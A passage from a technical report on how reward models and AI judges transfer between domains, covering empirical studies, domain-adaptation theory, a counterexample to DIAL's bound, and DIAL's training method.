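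When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard labels. Easy labels also did better when 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, error rates that are plausible in subjects where experts make many mistakes.

These experiments trained models to answer questions, not to judge answers, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. One of the methods resembles a reward model in that it scores each answer choice with a linear layer on top of the frozen language model, then picks the highest-scoring choice. But reward models usually have to rank long responses, and a wrong response can be fluent and mostly correct.

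The result also weakens as the difference in difficulty grows. On college science questions, Llama 2 recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. The test questions may have been in the model's pretraining data, in which case the easy examples might only have helped it recall answers. Because the measure requires correct answers to hard questions, it can't cover problems that nobody knows how to answer.

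Later evidence from an actual reward model is less encouraging. Wu and Choudhury's model, trained on fragments, performed far worse on whole essays than a model trained on essays. Essays don't break down into steps the way mathematics does. Each paragraph can be sound while the argument as a whole fails to reach a conclusion, and training on fragments doesn't teach a reward model to detect that.

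### From mathematics to law and history

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether process reward models trained on mathematics also work in other subjects. They used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and sampled about 150 questions from each. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 solutions per question, and each solution's vote was weighted by the lowest score the reward model gave any of its steps. The table shows how many percentage points two of these reward models added to the accuracy of majority voting.

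| Subject | Majority voting | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6% | +0.4 | +0.7 |

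The gains are mostly larger in subjects that involve more calculation. In law, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM raised the score by only the equivalent of half a question. Results were worse with best-of-n, where the mathematics-trained models failed to beat majority voting even in subjects close to mathematics, such as physics and engineering.

The likely reason is that errors differ between subjects. In algebra, most errors show up as a line that doesn't follow from the one before. In law, a step may follow from a rule that the solution has misstated, and a reward model has to know the rule to catch the error. Zeng and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they trained reward models on all 14 subjects. A model that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, did worse than one that started from the general-purpose Llama, and they attribute the difference to the Qwen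 model's weaker general knowledge.

### From mathematics to code

Code is much closer to mathematics, and transfer works much better. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on programming, both starting from Qwen2.5-72B, then used each to pick the best of several programs. The table averages results over four programming benchmarks, with eight programs per problem for the first two models and four for the third.

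| Model writing the programs | One program | Majority voting | Mathematics-trained reward model | Code-trained reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

Of the 12 comparisons, the mathematics-trained reward model did better in eight, tied in two and did worse in two. By the usual measure it recovered more than the whole gap, but the target-trained model may have been a weak reference. The target-trained model's labels came from a language model that annotated its own kind of reasoning about code. The mathematics labels came partly from people, and Chen and colleagues kept only steps where several language models agreed on where the error was. As with the translated preference data in the previous section, the mathematics-trained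 model may have done better because its labels were cleaner.

Chen and colleagues think the reward model detects patterns of reasoning that the two subjects share. They measured how similarly mathematics and code responses activate a language model's weights. The similarity index was 30.95 for responses that the reward models had selected and 26.75 for unselected responses. In one example, the score was high for passages that reconsider an earlier step. Reconsidering is a good habit in both subjects, but a solution can sound self-critical without being right, so this pattern could mislead a reward model as easily as help it.

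Training a judge on mathematics can also make it less accurate in another subject. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter generative judge that writes a critique before its verdict. After training on mathematics, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.6% to 96.4% in mathematics and from 86.8% to 91.6% in code, but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% in safety, where the judge has to decide whether a request deserves a refusal.

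A formula that Su and colleagues give for training on several domains helps explain both effects. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on domain d, λ_d the weight of that domain in training, and η the step size. After one small step of training, the loss on domain e changes by about

−η [ λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ_{d≠e} λ_d ⟨g_e, g_d⟩ ]

The first term is the benefit of training on domain e itself. The second adds up the effects of the other domains, and the inner product ⟨g_e, g_d⟩ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Pure transfer uses no data from e, so λ_e is zero and only the second term remains. Training on mathematics then improves the judge on code if similar weight changes help both subjects, and makes it worse on safety if safety needs opposite changes. The formula holds only for small steps, and gradients change during training, so it can't predict the result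 of a full training run.

### Moving the standard without the weights

Training changes both a judge's knowledge and the qualities it rewards. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate the two because it leaves the judge's weights unchanged. For each domain, a stronger language model uses 100 labeled comparisons to write an evaluation guide, called a skill. The guide gives principles for particular situations and a procedure for comparing responses. The judge receives this guide in its prompt.

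They tested whether a guide for one domain works in another, using Qwen3-8B as the judge and domains from three reward-model benchmarks. They report relative changes, and the table shows them converted to accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the judge usually picks from four responses, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Guide written for | Domain tested | No guide | This guide | The domain's own guide |
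| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning (RewardBench) | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 59.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | Reasoning (RewardBench) | 84.1% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Staying on topic (RewardBench 2) | Factual accuracy (RewardBench 2) | 52.2% | 41.1% | 64.3% |
| Factual accuracy (RewardBench 2) | Staying on topic (RewardBench 2) | 74.4% | 68.6% | 80.5% |
| Staying on topic (RewardBench 2) | Chat (RewardBench) | 94.4% | 81.0% | 93.7% |

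All six transfers among the mathematics and reasoning domains raised accuracy, and a guide from another domain sometimes did better than the domain's own. Among the five chat-related domains, 13 of 20 transfers lowered accuracy, even though these domains look similar, with ordinary questions and prose answers. A guide that puts relevance first can lead the judge to prefer a focused answer that contains a false claim.

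The judge had the same knowledge throughout, so the guide alone caused these losses. They directly demonstrate concept shift in domains that a developer might have grouped together as "chat". A reward model trained on preference pairs learns its priorities from labels instead of written instructions, and there is no obvious reason those priorities would transfer better. Yue and colleagues did not test guides across the two groups, so the results don't show how a mathematics guide would affect a chat judge.

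### Judging agents

The hardest responses to judge are often long series of actions. A language model working as an agent searches, calls software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes over a hundred or more turns. Two studies from 2026 tested whether judges of such work transfer between kinds of tasks, and they found opposite results.

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step using signals from inside the agent. A simple classifier can use the agent's hidden state, the embedding of the last token it wrote, to predict whether a step is correct. This works well as long as the earlier steps were correct. When they contain a mistake, the hidden state mostly reflects whether the new step agrees with what came before. Kim and colleagues built test cases in which the correct step contradicts an earlier error, and classifiers based on hidden states did no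 better than chance. Used as a reward, these classifiers would have penalized the agent for fixing its mistakes.

Attention features, which measure how the model distributes its attention over the earlier text, such as the share that goes to the preceding steps, held up better. They depend less on the content of a task. PAIR trains one classifier on hidden states, then gives its score and the attention features to a second classifier, which learns when to override the first. When Kim and colleagues left one type of mistake out of the second classifier's training, its performance on that type hardly dropped.

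PAIR was trained on GTA, a set of 229 tool-use tasks, and applied without changes to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. It ranked first among 16 methods, and the methods based on attention features ranked above those based only on hidden states. This suggests that a judge transfers better when it relies on how a model processes a task than on what the task is about, but the evidence comes from only one pair of benchmarks. The ranking also includes training methods that have no reward model to transfer, so it presumably compares the trained agents, and some of PAIR's success may be due to the policy.

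*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports a fuller test, which its model failed. The model predicts whether an agent's attempt at a task will succeed. An existing text encoder embeds each action and result, and a small neural network condenses the sequence of embeddings into one vector. For each new task, the model receives a few attempts with known outcomes, typically four successes and four failures, and averages the vectors of each group. It then classifies a new attempt by which average is closer to that attempt's vector.

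Gill and colleagues trained the network on one benchmark and tested it on new tasks from all three. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one. Like pairwise accuracy, it is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Training benchmark | Customer service | Function calling | Medical diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service | 0.923 | 0.745 | 0.619 |
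| Function calling | 0.763 | 0.879 | 0.617 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

In every case, a network trained on a different benchmark did worse than one with random weights. This can happen because the text encoder's embeddings already contain useful information, and a random network preserves much of it. Training on customer service keeps what matters for customer service and discards much of the rest. Without the comparison to random weights, a score of 0.796 on customer service would have looked like successful transfer from medicine. Le and colleagues' "gap recovered" measure can't reveal this harm either, because its baseline is a trained model.

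The same network transferred well to attempts by other language models. When Gill and colleagues trained it on attempts by one language model and tested it on those of another, AUROC averaged 0.795. Training on two language models raised this to 0.835, close to the figure of about 0.86 for language models that were in the training data. So the network learned to recognize success in a domain regardless of which language model made the attempt.

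The two studies differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. PAIR applies simple classifiers, which have little capacity to specialize, to the internal signals of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The other model trains a new network on text embeddings alone, using fewer than 100 tasks for each combination of benchmark and language model. Kim and colleagues also report no comparison with an untrained version. Developers who want to reuse a judge of agents in a new domain should probably run that comparison first.

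### Training on one domain or on many

Instead of transferring a reward model from one domain, developers can train it on several at once. Zeng and colleagues tried this remedy for law and history. They took up to 500 further MMLU-Pro questions per subject and had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 solutions to each. They then had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama look for the first wrong step in every solution, producing 84,098 labeled solutions. They fine-tuned a mathematics-trained reward model on these to create VersaPRM.

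VersaPRM did better than the mathematics-trained models in all 14 subjects. In law, it improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The table above shows Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's smaller gain from only 16 solutions. VersaPRM also slightly improved the law answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the one that wrote VersaPRM's training solutions.

Some of this gain might have come from practice with MMLU-Pro's format. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on the mathematics questions alone and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The model trained on the mixed sample gave better results outside mathematics, as expected, and slightly better ones in mathematics too.

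The agent study by Gill and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A network trained on all three benchmarks came within 0.015 of the specialist on each one, while the best transfer to any benchmark fell short of that benchmark's specialist by about 0.1 or more. A single network could therefore cover all three domains with little loss in performance, but only because its training data included all three.

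Su and colleagues found larger drops in performance. They appear to have added domains one after another, because they report each drop relative to the previous stage.

| Training so far | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

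Training on mathematics alone closed about 72% of the gap in code performance to the model trained on both subjects. Safety required training on safety data, which added 14 points, but the mathematics score fell nearly four points from its peak along the way. To avoid such losses, Su and colleagues first train a specialist judge for each domain, then combine the specialists into a new judge. The new judge writes critiques and is corrected using the probability that the relevant specialist assigns to each token. This improved the average across eight benchmarks by about 5% relative to ordinary mixed training.

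Smaller judges may struggle to apply several standards at once. Yue and colleagues wrote a single guide for general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with separate branches for different kinds of task. The guide helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which Yue and colleagues suspect had trouble following the branches.

Training on many domains therefore usually beats transferring from one, but it requires labels in every domain, which the developer lacks. A language model can produce the labels, as it did for VersaPRM, but that model was given the correct answer to every question. Zeng and colleagues checked its labels by hand and agreed with 83% of the solutions it had marked as correct. When they removed the answers and the definitions of a good and a bad step, that agreement fell to 7%. If mathematicians can state a result formally, a computer can check the proof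 without a learned judge, but no such checker exists for a legal memorandum or a medical diagnosis.

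## When accuracy in one domain guarantees accuracy in another

The transfers described so far range from full recovery to harm, so a developer without target labels would like a guarantee that the reward model will be accurate in the new domain. That guarantee would have to come from source labels and unlabeled target text. Learning theorists have looked for such guarantees since the mid-2000s, in a field called domain adaptation. Most of their theorems concern classifiers, but they also apply to a reward model if it is treated as a classifier that takes a prompt with two responses in random order and predicts which response is better. Its error rate is then one minus its pairwise accuracy.

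### The standard bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result for binary classification, where each answer is simply right or wrong. Let H be the set of models under consideration, such as all the reward models that one network can represent. For every model h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h in the source and target domains. Two models in H may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest such difference in disagreement rates for any pair of models in H. The term λ is the lowest total error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single model h* in H achieves.

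The proof compares h with h*. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s two errors. For example, a source error of 0.10, a half-distance of 0.05 and a λ of 0.08 guarantee a target error of at most 0.23.

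A developer can estimate the source error from source labels and the distance from unlabeled text. To estimate a closely related distance, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best classifier misclassifies a share e of the inputs, half the distance is 1 − 2e, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it is never wrong. A classifier can easily tell Korean from English, so the distance between raw texts can reach its maximum. The bound is then useless, which is one reason to compare embeddings instead.

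λ can't be estimated this way, because it includes an error rate in the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, and they warn that training on the source domain can't be expected to work if no model does well in both domains. A developer who has some target labels can rely less on this assumption. If training minimizes a weighted sum of the two domains' errors, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the source, that sum differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ).

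Even at a distance of zero, the bound is usually too loose to predict a reward model's accuracy, because λ includes the noise in people's preferences in both domains. On legal-advice questions, Wu and Choudhury report 77% accuracy for a reward model trained and tested on the original English posts, and 69% on the Korean pairs for a model trained on both English and Korean labels. If no reward model could do much better, λ would be about 0.23 + 0.31 = 0.54. Adding a source error of 0.23 would give an error bound of 0.77, which is higher than the 0.5 error of random guessing. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting accuracy.

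### The Wasserstein version

A different distance suits models whose outputs change smoothly. A function f is K-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than K per unit of distance:

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K · ρ(a, b)

where ρ(a, b) is the distance between a and b. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W1, treats two distributions as equally large piles of earth. It is the smallest average distance the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other. Suppose half of the source responses lie at 0 on a line and half at 1, while half of the target responses lie at 0.1 and half at 1.1. Shifting every source response by 0.1 produces the target distribution, so W1 is 0.1.

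By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, W1 is also the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages over the two distributions. The averages of a K-Lipschitz function can therefore differ by at most K · W1. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, used this to prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K · W1(S, T) + λ

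Their result is for the absolute loss, which is the absolute difference between the model's output (a number from 0 to 1) and the true labeling rule's. They assume that every model in H is K-Lipschitz and that both domains share one labeling rule. The proof is the same as before, except for the step from disagreement in the target domain to disagreement in the source domain. The difference between two K-Lipschitz models is 2K-Lipschitz, so their average disagreement differs between the two domains by at most 2K · W1.

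The bound still needs λ, even though the labeling rule is the same everywhere, because the rule may change more abruptly between inputs than any K-Lipschitz model can. In that case, no single K-Lipschitz model is accurate in both domains.

A small W1 also guarantees little without a limit on K. Dividing every embedding by ten divides W1 by ten without making the domains more similar. The layer applied to the embeddings then needs a K ten times as large to give the same scores, so the product K · W1 stays the same.

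### A theorem without λ

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, trains a reward model to shrink the Wasserstein distance between its source and target embeddings. They justify it with a theorem about the error

ε(r) = E[σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺))]

which is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong response winning. Every wrongly ranked pair contributes at least 0.5 to this average, so the share of such pairs is at most 2ε(r). Their Theorem 1 states that for any K-Lipschitz reward model r,

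ε_T(r) ≤ ε_S(r) + 2K · ¼ · W1(S, T)

The ¼ is the maximum slope of σ, and W1 is the distance between the distributions of single responses (with their prompts) in the two domains. This bound has no λ, unlike the ones above. If it were true, a developer could guarantee accuracy in the target domain without any labels from it.

The proof begins with g(x, y, y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). Moving either response changes its reward by at most K times the distance moved, and σ reduces the effect to at most a quarter of that. So g is Lipschitz, and this part of the proof is correct. (The factor of 2 is not even necessary if the distance between two pairs is the sum of the distances between their responses.)

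Wu and Choudhury then rewrite the error as the average of h_r(x, y) over single responses, where h_r(x, y) is the average of g(x, y, y′) over responses y′ from the same domain. Because h_r is Lipschitz too, they conclude that its source and target averages differ by at most 2K · ¼ · W1.

This rewriting loses the labels that mark which response was preferred. In the definition of the error, y is the rejected response and y′ is the preferred one. When both come from the same pool of responses, each pair appears equally often in both orders. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the average is then exactly ½ for every reward model. The proof also treats h_r as the same function in both domains, although h_r depends on which domain supplies y′.

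### A counterexample

A small example constructed for this report shows that the theorem itself is false. All responses answer the same prompt, each response is a point z on a line, and the reward model is r(z) = 4z, so K is 4.

| | Source | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred response | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rejected response | 0 | 1.1 |
| Reward of preferred response | 4 | 0.4 |
| Reward of rejected response | 0 | 4.4 |
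| Error | σ(−4) = 0.018 | σ(4) = 0.982 |

These are the points from the earlier example, so W1 is 0.1. The theorem bounds the target error at 0.018 + 2 · 4 · ¼ · 0.1 = 0.218, but the actual error is 0.982. The reward model ranks every source pair correctly and every target pair wrongly.

The example satisfies the theorem's assumption that both domains share one true reward function, because a function that equals 0 at 0, 1 at 0.1, 1 at 1 and 0 at 1.1 produces both preferences. This function rises and falls steeply, but the theorem doesn't limit how fast the true reward can change.

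The theorem leaves out λ, the lowest total error one model can achieve across the two domains. A 4-Lipschitz model's scores for 0 and 0.1 can differ by at most 0.4, as can its scores for 1 and 1.1. Its margins in favor of the right response in the source and target domains can therefore add up to at most 0.8. Total error is lowest when the margin is 0.4 in each domain. Each error is then σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40, so λ is about 0.80.

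The theorem can be repaired by applying the bound of Shen and colleagues to whole pairs. The input is a pair in random order, the model's output is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), and the label is 1 if y is better and 0 otherwise. The absolute loss then equals Wu and Choudhury's error, which gives

ε_T(r) ≤ ε_S(r) + 2 · (K/4) · W1(pairs) + λ

In the example, the distance between pairs is 0.2, because both responses move by 0.1. The bound is about 0.018 + 0.4 + 0.80 = 1.22. This bound is true but uninformative, since the error can never exceed 1.

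Measuring the distance between ordered pairs, with the rejected response always first, also removes the need for λ. In the example that distance is 2.0, because the rejected response moves from 0 to 1.1 and the preferred one from 1 to 0.1. But ordering the target pairs requires target labels. DIAL's measured results don't depend on the theorem, but the theorem can't explain them or predict where else the method will work.

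### How matching embeddings can raise λ

Training can shrink the distance between source and target embeddings almost to zero while keeping the source error low. The remaining term, λ, is the lowest combined error on the two domains that any single model can reach. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) proves that replacing text with embeddings can never lower λ and may raise it. Any model that uses only the embedding is also one of the models that could use the whole text, so the best such model can't beat the best model overall.

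*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a construction in which λ rises from 0 to 1. Here x can stand for the length of an answer on some scale. The source domain consists of short answers, with x spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the longer half is good. The target domain consists of long answers, with x spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the shorter half is good. The rule that an answer is good when x is between −½ and 3/2 is right about every answer in both domains, so λ starts at 0.

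If the embedding now adds 1 to every source value and subtracts 1 from every target value, both domains run evenly from 0 to 1 and their distributions match perfectly. But the embedding then records only whether an answer is long for its domain. Source answers are good above ½ and bad below it, while target answers are the reverse. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a model's two error rates always sum to 1, and a model that learns the source domain perfectly gets every target answer wrong.

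Matching embeddings also causes errors when the share of good responses differs between domains. Suppose half of the source responses are good but only 20% of the target responses are. A classifier that is perfect on the source labels half of the source responses good. If the embeddings match exactly, it also labels half of the target responses good, so it must mislabel at least 30% of the target responses. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the combined error across the two domains, but in this example the bound is only about 0.04. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that minimizing source error while matching features is "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ.

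Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this when they matched embeddings between sets of handwritten and photographed digits. Accuracy on the target set rose quickly at first, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source training data kept improving.

When preference pairs are in random order, each position wins half the time, so the label shares are equal across domains. The lower bound is then zero and rules nothing out, but the combined error can still be large. It is 1 in the construction with answer lengths, where the bound is also zero. Moreover, DIAL matches single responses rather than pairs, and these may well be better on average in one domain than in the other.

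### Many ways to match two domains

Sending each target value x to 2 − x instead of x − 1 is a better way to match the embeddings of short and long answers. The target answers are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the good ones now land above ½, where the good source answers are, and λ stays at 0. Both embeddings make the distance zero and allow a source error of zero, so minimizing those two quantities does not favor the right embedding.

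The correspondence problem is that two sets of unlabeled text can be matched in many ways, most of them wrong. If each domain contains ten equally common kinds of response, there are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to match them one to one.

A wrong match can also come from keeping the wrong feature. Johansson and colleagues show this with points in a square, but the same example works with correctness and length. Suppose that all correct answers in the source domain are short and all wrong ones are long, while the reverse is true in the target domain. Half of the answers in each domain are correct, so half are also long. An embedding that keeps only correctness has the same distribution in both domains, and so does one that keeps only length. Either embedding is enough to predict every source label, but the first leads to a target error of 0 and the second to a target error of 1.

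Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a similar risk. If the source task is to find the vegetable in a list of fruit and the target task is to find the fruit in a list of vegetables, a reward model may learn "not fruit" instead of "the odd one out". They suggest using more varied target data, which would rule out some wrong matches. *Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for RL via Preference Consistency*, which studies transfer in simulated robotics tasks, calls this difficulty the "correspondence identifiability issue". Its remedy is preference feedback, which a developer without labels doesn't have.

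In practice, pretraining probably narrows the choice a lot, because a multilingual model already matches many sentences with their translations, and small adjustments should mostly preserve the right matches. A developer can check this with translated text, but that won't show whether readers of both languages prefer the same answers.

### Overlap between the domains

A guarantee is possible without λ if the two domains overlap, meaning that every kind of target example also occurs in the source data, and the labeling rule is the same in both. The source labels then provide the information needed for the target domain, and the developer can give more weight to the source examples that are common there. However, overlap is rare in raw text, and creating it with embeddings brings back the earlier difficulty. Johansson and colleagues prove a bound based on overlap, but it includes an extra term,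 which they call "unobservable", for information that the embedding discards unevenly between the domains. The term is zero if the embedding discards nothing, but such an embedding doesn't create any overlap.

Recent theory about preferences mostly assumes overlap. Tang and colleagues compare the average reward a policy appears to earn with the average it really earns. They assume one true reward function with values from 0 to 1, and prove that

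|average predicted reward − average true reward| ≤ C · √L

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data that supplied its labels. The coverage coefficient C is √(1 + χ²), and the χ² divergence grows as the policy's prompts and responses become rarer in that data. C is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses.

Suppose a tenth of the labeled prompts are about law, and the developer uses the reward model only on those legal prompts. The prompt factor is √10, or about 3.2. If √L is 0.1 and the responses come from the same distribution as before, the average reward can be off by up to 0.32. If the labeled data had no legal prompts, C would be infinite and the theorem would give no guarantee. The result is therefore better suited to a policy that drifts during training than to a new language. A developer also can't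 calculate L directly, because preference labels don't reveal the true reward.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the trained policy's shortfall from the best achievable policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of feedback, so four times as much feedback halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of the relevant features and that the data cover those features well enough, a condition called "feature coverage". According to the paper, the bounds may understate the risks when human preferences are more complicated.

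Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask when labels on some texts determine people's preferences on texts nobody has labeled. They require the texts to overlap in features such as factual accuracy, tone and length, because labeled texts cannot cover every possible wording. These features must capture everything that affects preferences, and every combination of them must be possible in the labeled data. The second condition is demanding because, with ten yes-or-no features per response, a pair of responses has more than a million possible feature combinations for each kind of prompt.

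Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also require that no hidden trait of the annotators affects both what they read and what they prefer. They give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on such data can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the reader. If it scores answers to patients' specialized questions, it may favor jargon that patients don't want.

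*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* takes another route.

This 2025 paper considers a developer who has several imperfect source reward models and keeps collecting new feedback while training the policy. Its algorithm quickly adapts to the best source model without knowing the models' quality in advance. The total shortfall after T rounds grows only in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. The source models can be wrong about the target domain because the new feedback corrects them, which means the guarantee depends on target labels.

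### The assumption that unlabeled data cannot test

Without overlap or target labels, a developer has to assume that λ is small, meaning that a single reward model using only the method's embeddings can rank responses well in both domains. This assumption is necessary both for reusing a source model unchanged and for methods that match embeddings.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a shared labeling rule and a small distance between the source and target distributions do not guarantee accuracy on the target. In its example, source and target points alternate along a line, with every source point labeled 0 and every target point labeled 1. The models in H can only split the line at a threshold. As the number of points grows, the distance approaches zero, but λ, the lowest combined source and target error of any model in H, approaches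 1. A model that labels every point 0 is perfect on the source and wrong about every target point.

The example also shows that an alternative bound from Zhao and colleagues doesn't hold for every class of models, although they state it for any class. Their bound replaces λ with the difference between the two domains' labeling rules, which is zero here because the domains share a rule. The source error is also zero and the distance is tiny, but the target error is 1. The bound holds if the labeling rules belong to H, which is another assumption that a developer can't check without target labels.

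No method that uses only source labels and unlabeled target text can guarantee accuracy on the target, even when one labeling rule fits both domains and the distance between them is tiny. For any such method and any amount of data, Ben-David and colleagues construct a case that meets both conditions but in which the target error is at least ½ with probability at least ½. They take two labeling rules that agree on all source points and give opposite labels to all target points. The method receives the same data under either rule, so it produces the same model. That model's target error rates under the two rules sum to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more.

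The standard bound leads to a similar conclusion about λ. Imagine a second target domain with the same text but every preference reversed, and let λ′ be its value of λ. A model with target error ε_T(h) has an error of 1 − ε_T(h) in the reversed domain. Substituting this into the bound gives

λ + λ′ ≥ 1 − ½ d(S, T)

If the embeddings match perfectly, λ and λ′ add up to at least 1, so at most one of them can be below ½. The unlabeled text is identical in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which case applies. Collecting more unlabeled text makes the distance estimate more precise but provides no information about λ.

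People's standards are unlikely to reverse completely between most real domains, and a few target labels would reveal it if they did. If a reward model ranks either 70% or 30% of target pairs correctly, we can test it on 25 randomly chosen labeled pairs and see whether it gets most of them right. This identifies the true figure more than 98% of the time. Smaller changes in standards are more plausible, and detecting them takes far more labels.

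## Training a reward model to treat both domains alike

Unlabeled target text may help make a reward model accurate in the target domain, though it can't prove that the model will be accurate there. One method is to train the embeddings until they can't be used to predict which domain a text came from, while also training the model on source labels to predict which responses people prefer. If a good Korean answer and a good English answer end up with similar embeddings, a scoring layer fitted to English will give them similar scores.

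DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), which Wu and Choudhury presented at a 2025 workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference, applies this idea to reward models. Its main components come from older work on classifiers.

### From a domain classifier to a critic

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attached two classifiers to the same embeddings in one network. The label predictor learns the task from labeled source data, and the domain classifier learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. Training adjusts each classifier to lower its own loss, but it adjusts the embeddings to lower the label predictor's loss and raise the domain classifier's. A "gradient reversal layer" before the domain classifier makes this possible by passing embeddings forward unchanged and multiplying the gradient by a negative number on the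 way back.

The aim is to reduce the distance term in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues.

The training signal weakens when the domains are easy to tell apart. If the domain classifier assigns probability p to the correct domain, the gradient of its loss with respect to its raw output has size 1 − p. At p = 0.6 the gradient is 0.4, but at p = 0.999 it is only 0.001, and the embeddings barely change. Since English and Korean use different alphabets, a classifier would probably become that confident almost immediately.

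Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the domain classifier with a critic, a small network that gives each embedding an unrestricted score instead of a probability. They trained the critic to maximize the average source score minus the average target score. If the critic is 1-Lipschitz, the maximum is the Wasserstein distance, by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. The critic's scores don't level off as probabilities do near 0 and 1, so the gradient stays useful even when the domains are far apart.

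Shen and colleagues compared the methods on Amazon reviews, where a model trained on reviews of one kind of product, such as books, has to tell positive from negative reviews of another, such as kitchen appliances. Over 12 such transfers, accuracy averaged 77.8% with source training alone, 80.7% with a domain classifier and 82.4% with a critic. On a set of image-recognition transfers, the averages were 85.4%, 87.7% and 92.7%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use each method's best result from a search over settings, and a developer without target labels couldn't tell which settings were best.

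### How DIAL trains a reward model

DIAL takes labeled source pairs (x, y⁺, y⁻) and unlabeled target examples (x, y), each a prompt with one response. Wu and Choudhury start from Gemma-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and replace its next-word prediction layer with two heads that take the same 2,048-dimensional embedding as input. The reward head is a single linear layer that outputs a reward r(x, y). The critic head is a small network with two hidden layers that outputs a critic score d(x, y). Wu and Choudhury fine-tune the language model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them.

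Training uses three quantities:

L_distance = average d(source) − average d(target)

L_penalty = average (‖∇d‖ − 1)²

L_preference = −average log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

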